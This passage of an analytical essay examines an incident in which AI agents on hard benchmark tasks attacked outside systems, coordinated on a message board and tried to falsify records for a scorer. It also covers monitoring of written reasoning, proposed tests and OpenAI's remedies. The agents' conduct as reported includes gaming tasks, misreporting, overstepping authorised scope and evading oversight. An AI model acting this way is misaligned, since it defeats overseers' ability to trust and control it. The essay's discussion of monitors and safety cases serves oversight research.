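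The agents made little effort to hide their written reasoning and seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. A monitor that depends on this reasoning is therefore useful only while models keep writing honestly about what they are doing. To that extent, the second reading also depends on a kind of trustworthiness.

The attack shows that this containment was inadequate, but not that every practical form of containment would be. The agents' failure also doesn't show that developers know how to build better ones.

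### What would tell the readings apart

The most direct test would be to run similar agents on similar tasks, fully monitored by a system that nobody had adjusted to fit the incident. Researchers would check whether the monitor raised the alarm in time and whether staff then stopped the run. They would also need to tell some of the agents about the monitor, since agents that expected a scorer to read their records tried to falsify them. If the checks still worked, the case for relying on them would be much stronger. If agents learned to hide their reasoning, or found new ways out faster than engineers could close them, that would be further evidence that safety depends on the agents' motives.

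A second test would change the tasks and keep the containment the same. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Researchers could remove the impossible tasks, or let an agent stop and report that a task seemed broken without losing marks. If the misconduct nearly disappeared, ordinary engineering could solve much of the problem. If agents still attacked outside systems when they had an honest way to succeed, the fault would lie in the model itself rather than in the tasks.

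Nobody can currently run these tests on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Records of its training could still be useful. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Outsiders would need much deeper access from the company to answer these questions.

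### What the developers changed

OpenAI acted on both readings. It tightened its requirements for alignment and added isolation and monitoring. Its new training rewards models for how they complete a task as well as whether they complete it. A model can earn a reward by recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

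A reward for calling a task impossible is also a proxy. If it were as large as the reward for solving the task, an agent could earn full reward by giving up on all 898 tasks in ExploitGym, including the 700 that models have solved at least once. To prevent this, the grader has to know which tasks are really broken, which was already hard to establish.

The changes to containment include more isolated environments and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a run automatically, which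 would make it rely less on staff judgment and more on the monitor.

The company also paused some training while it made these changes. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have treated the model's own conduct as a condition of release, even though it had strengthened the checks around its models. Because the decision was costly, it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a statement would be. But a model that passes the same tests may still be unsafe, especially if it can recognise them.

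OpenAI has also called for safety cases that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A combined case would be informative only if it showed what happens when one of the three fails. If the argument still holds when the alignment training has failed, people can use the system without trusting it. If it doesn't, they are relying on the model's good behaviour and need evidence that the model would behave well without the checks.
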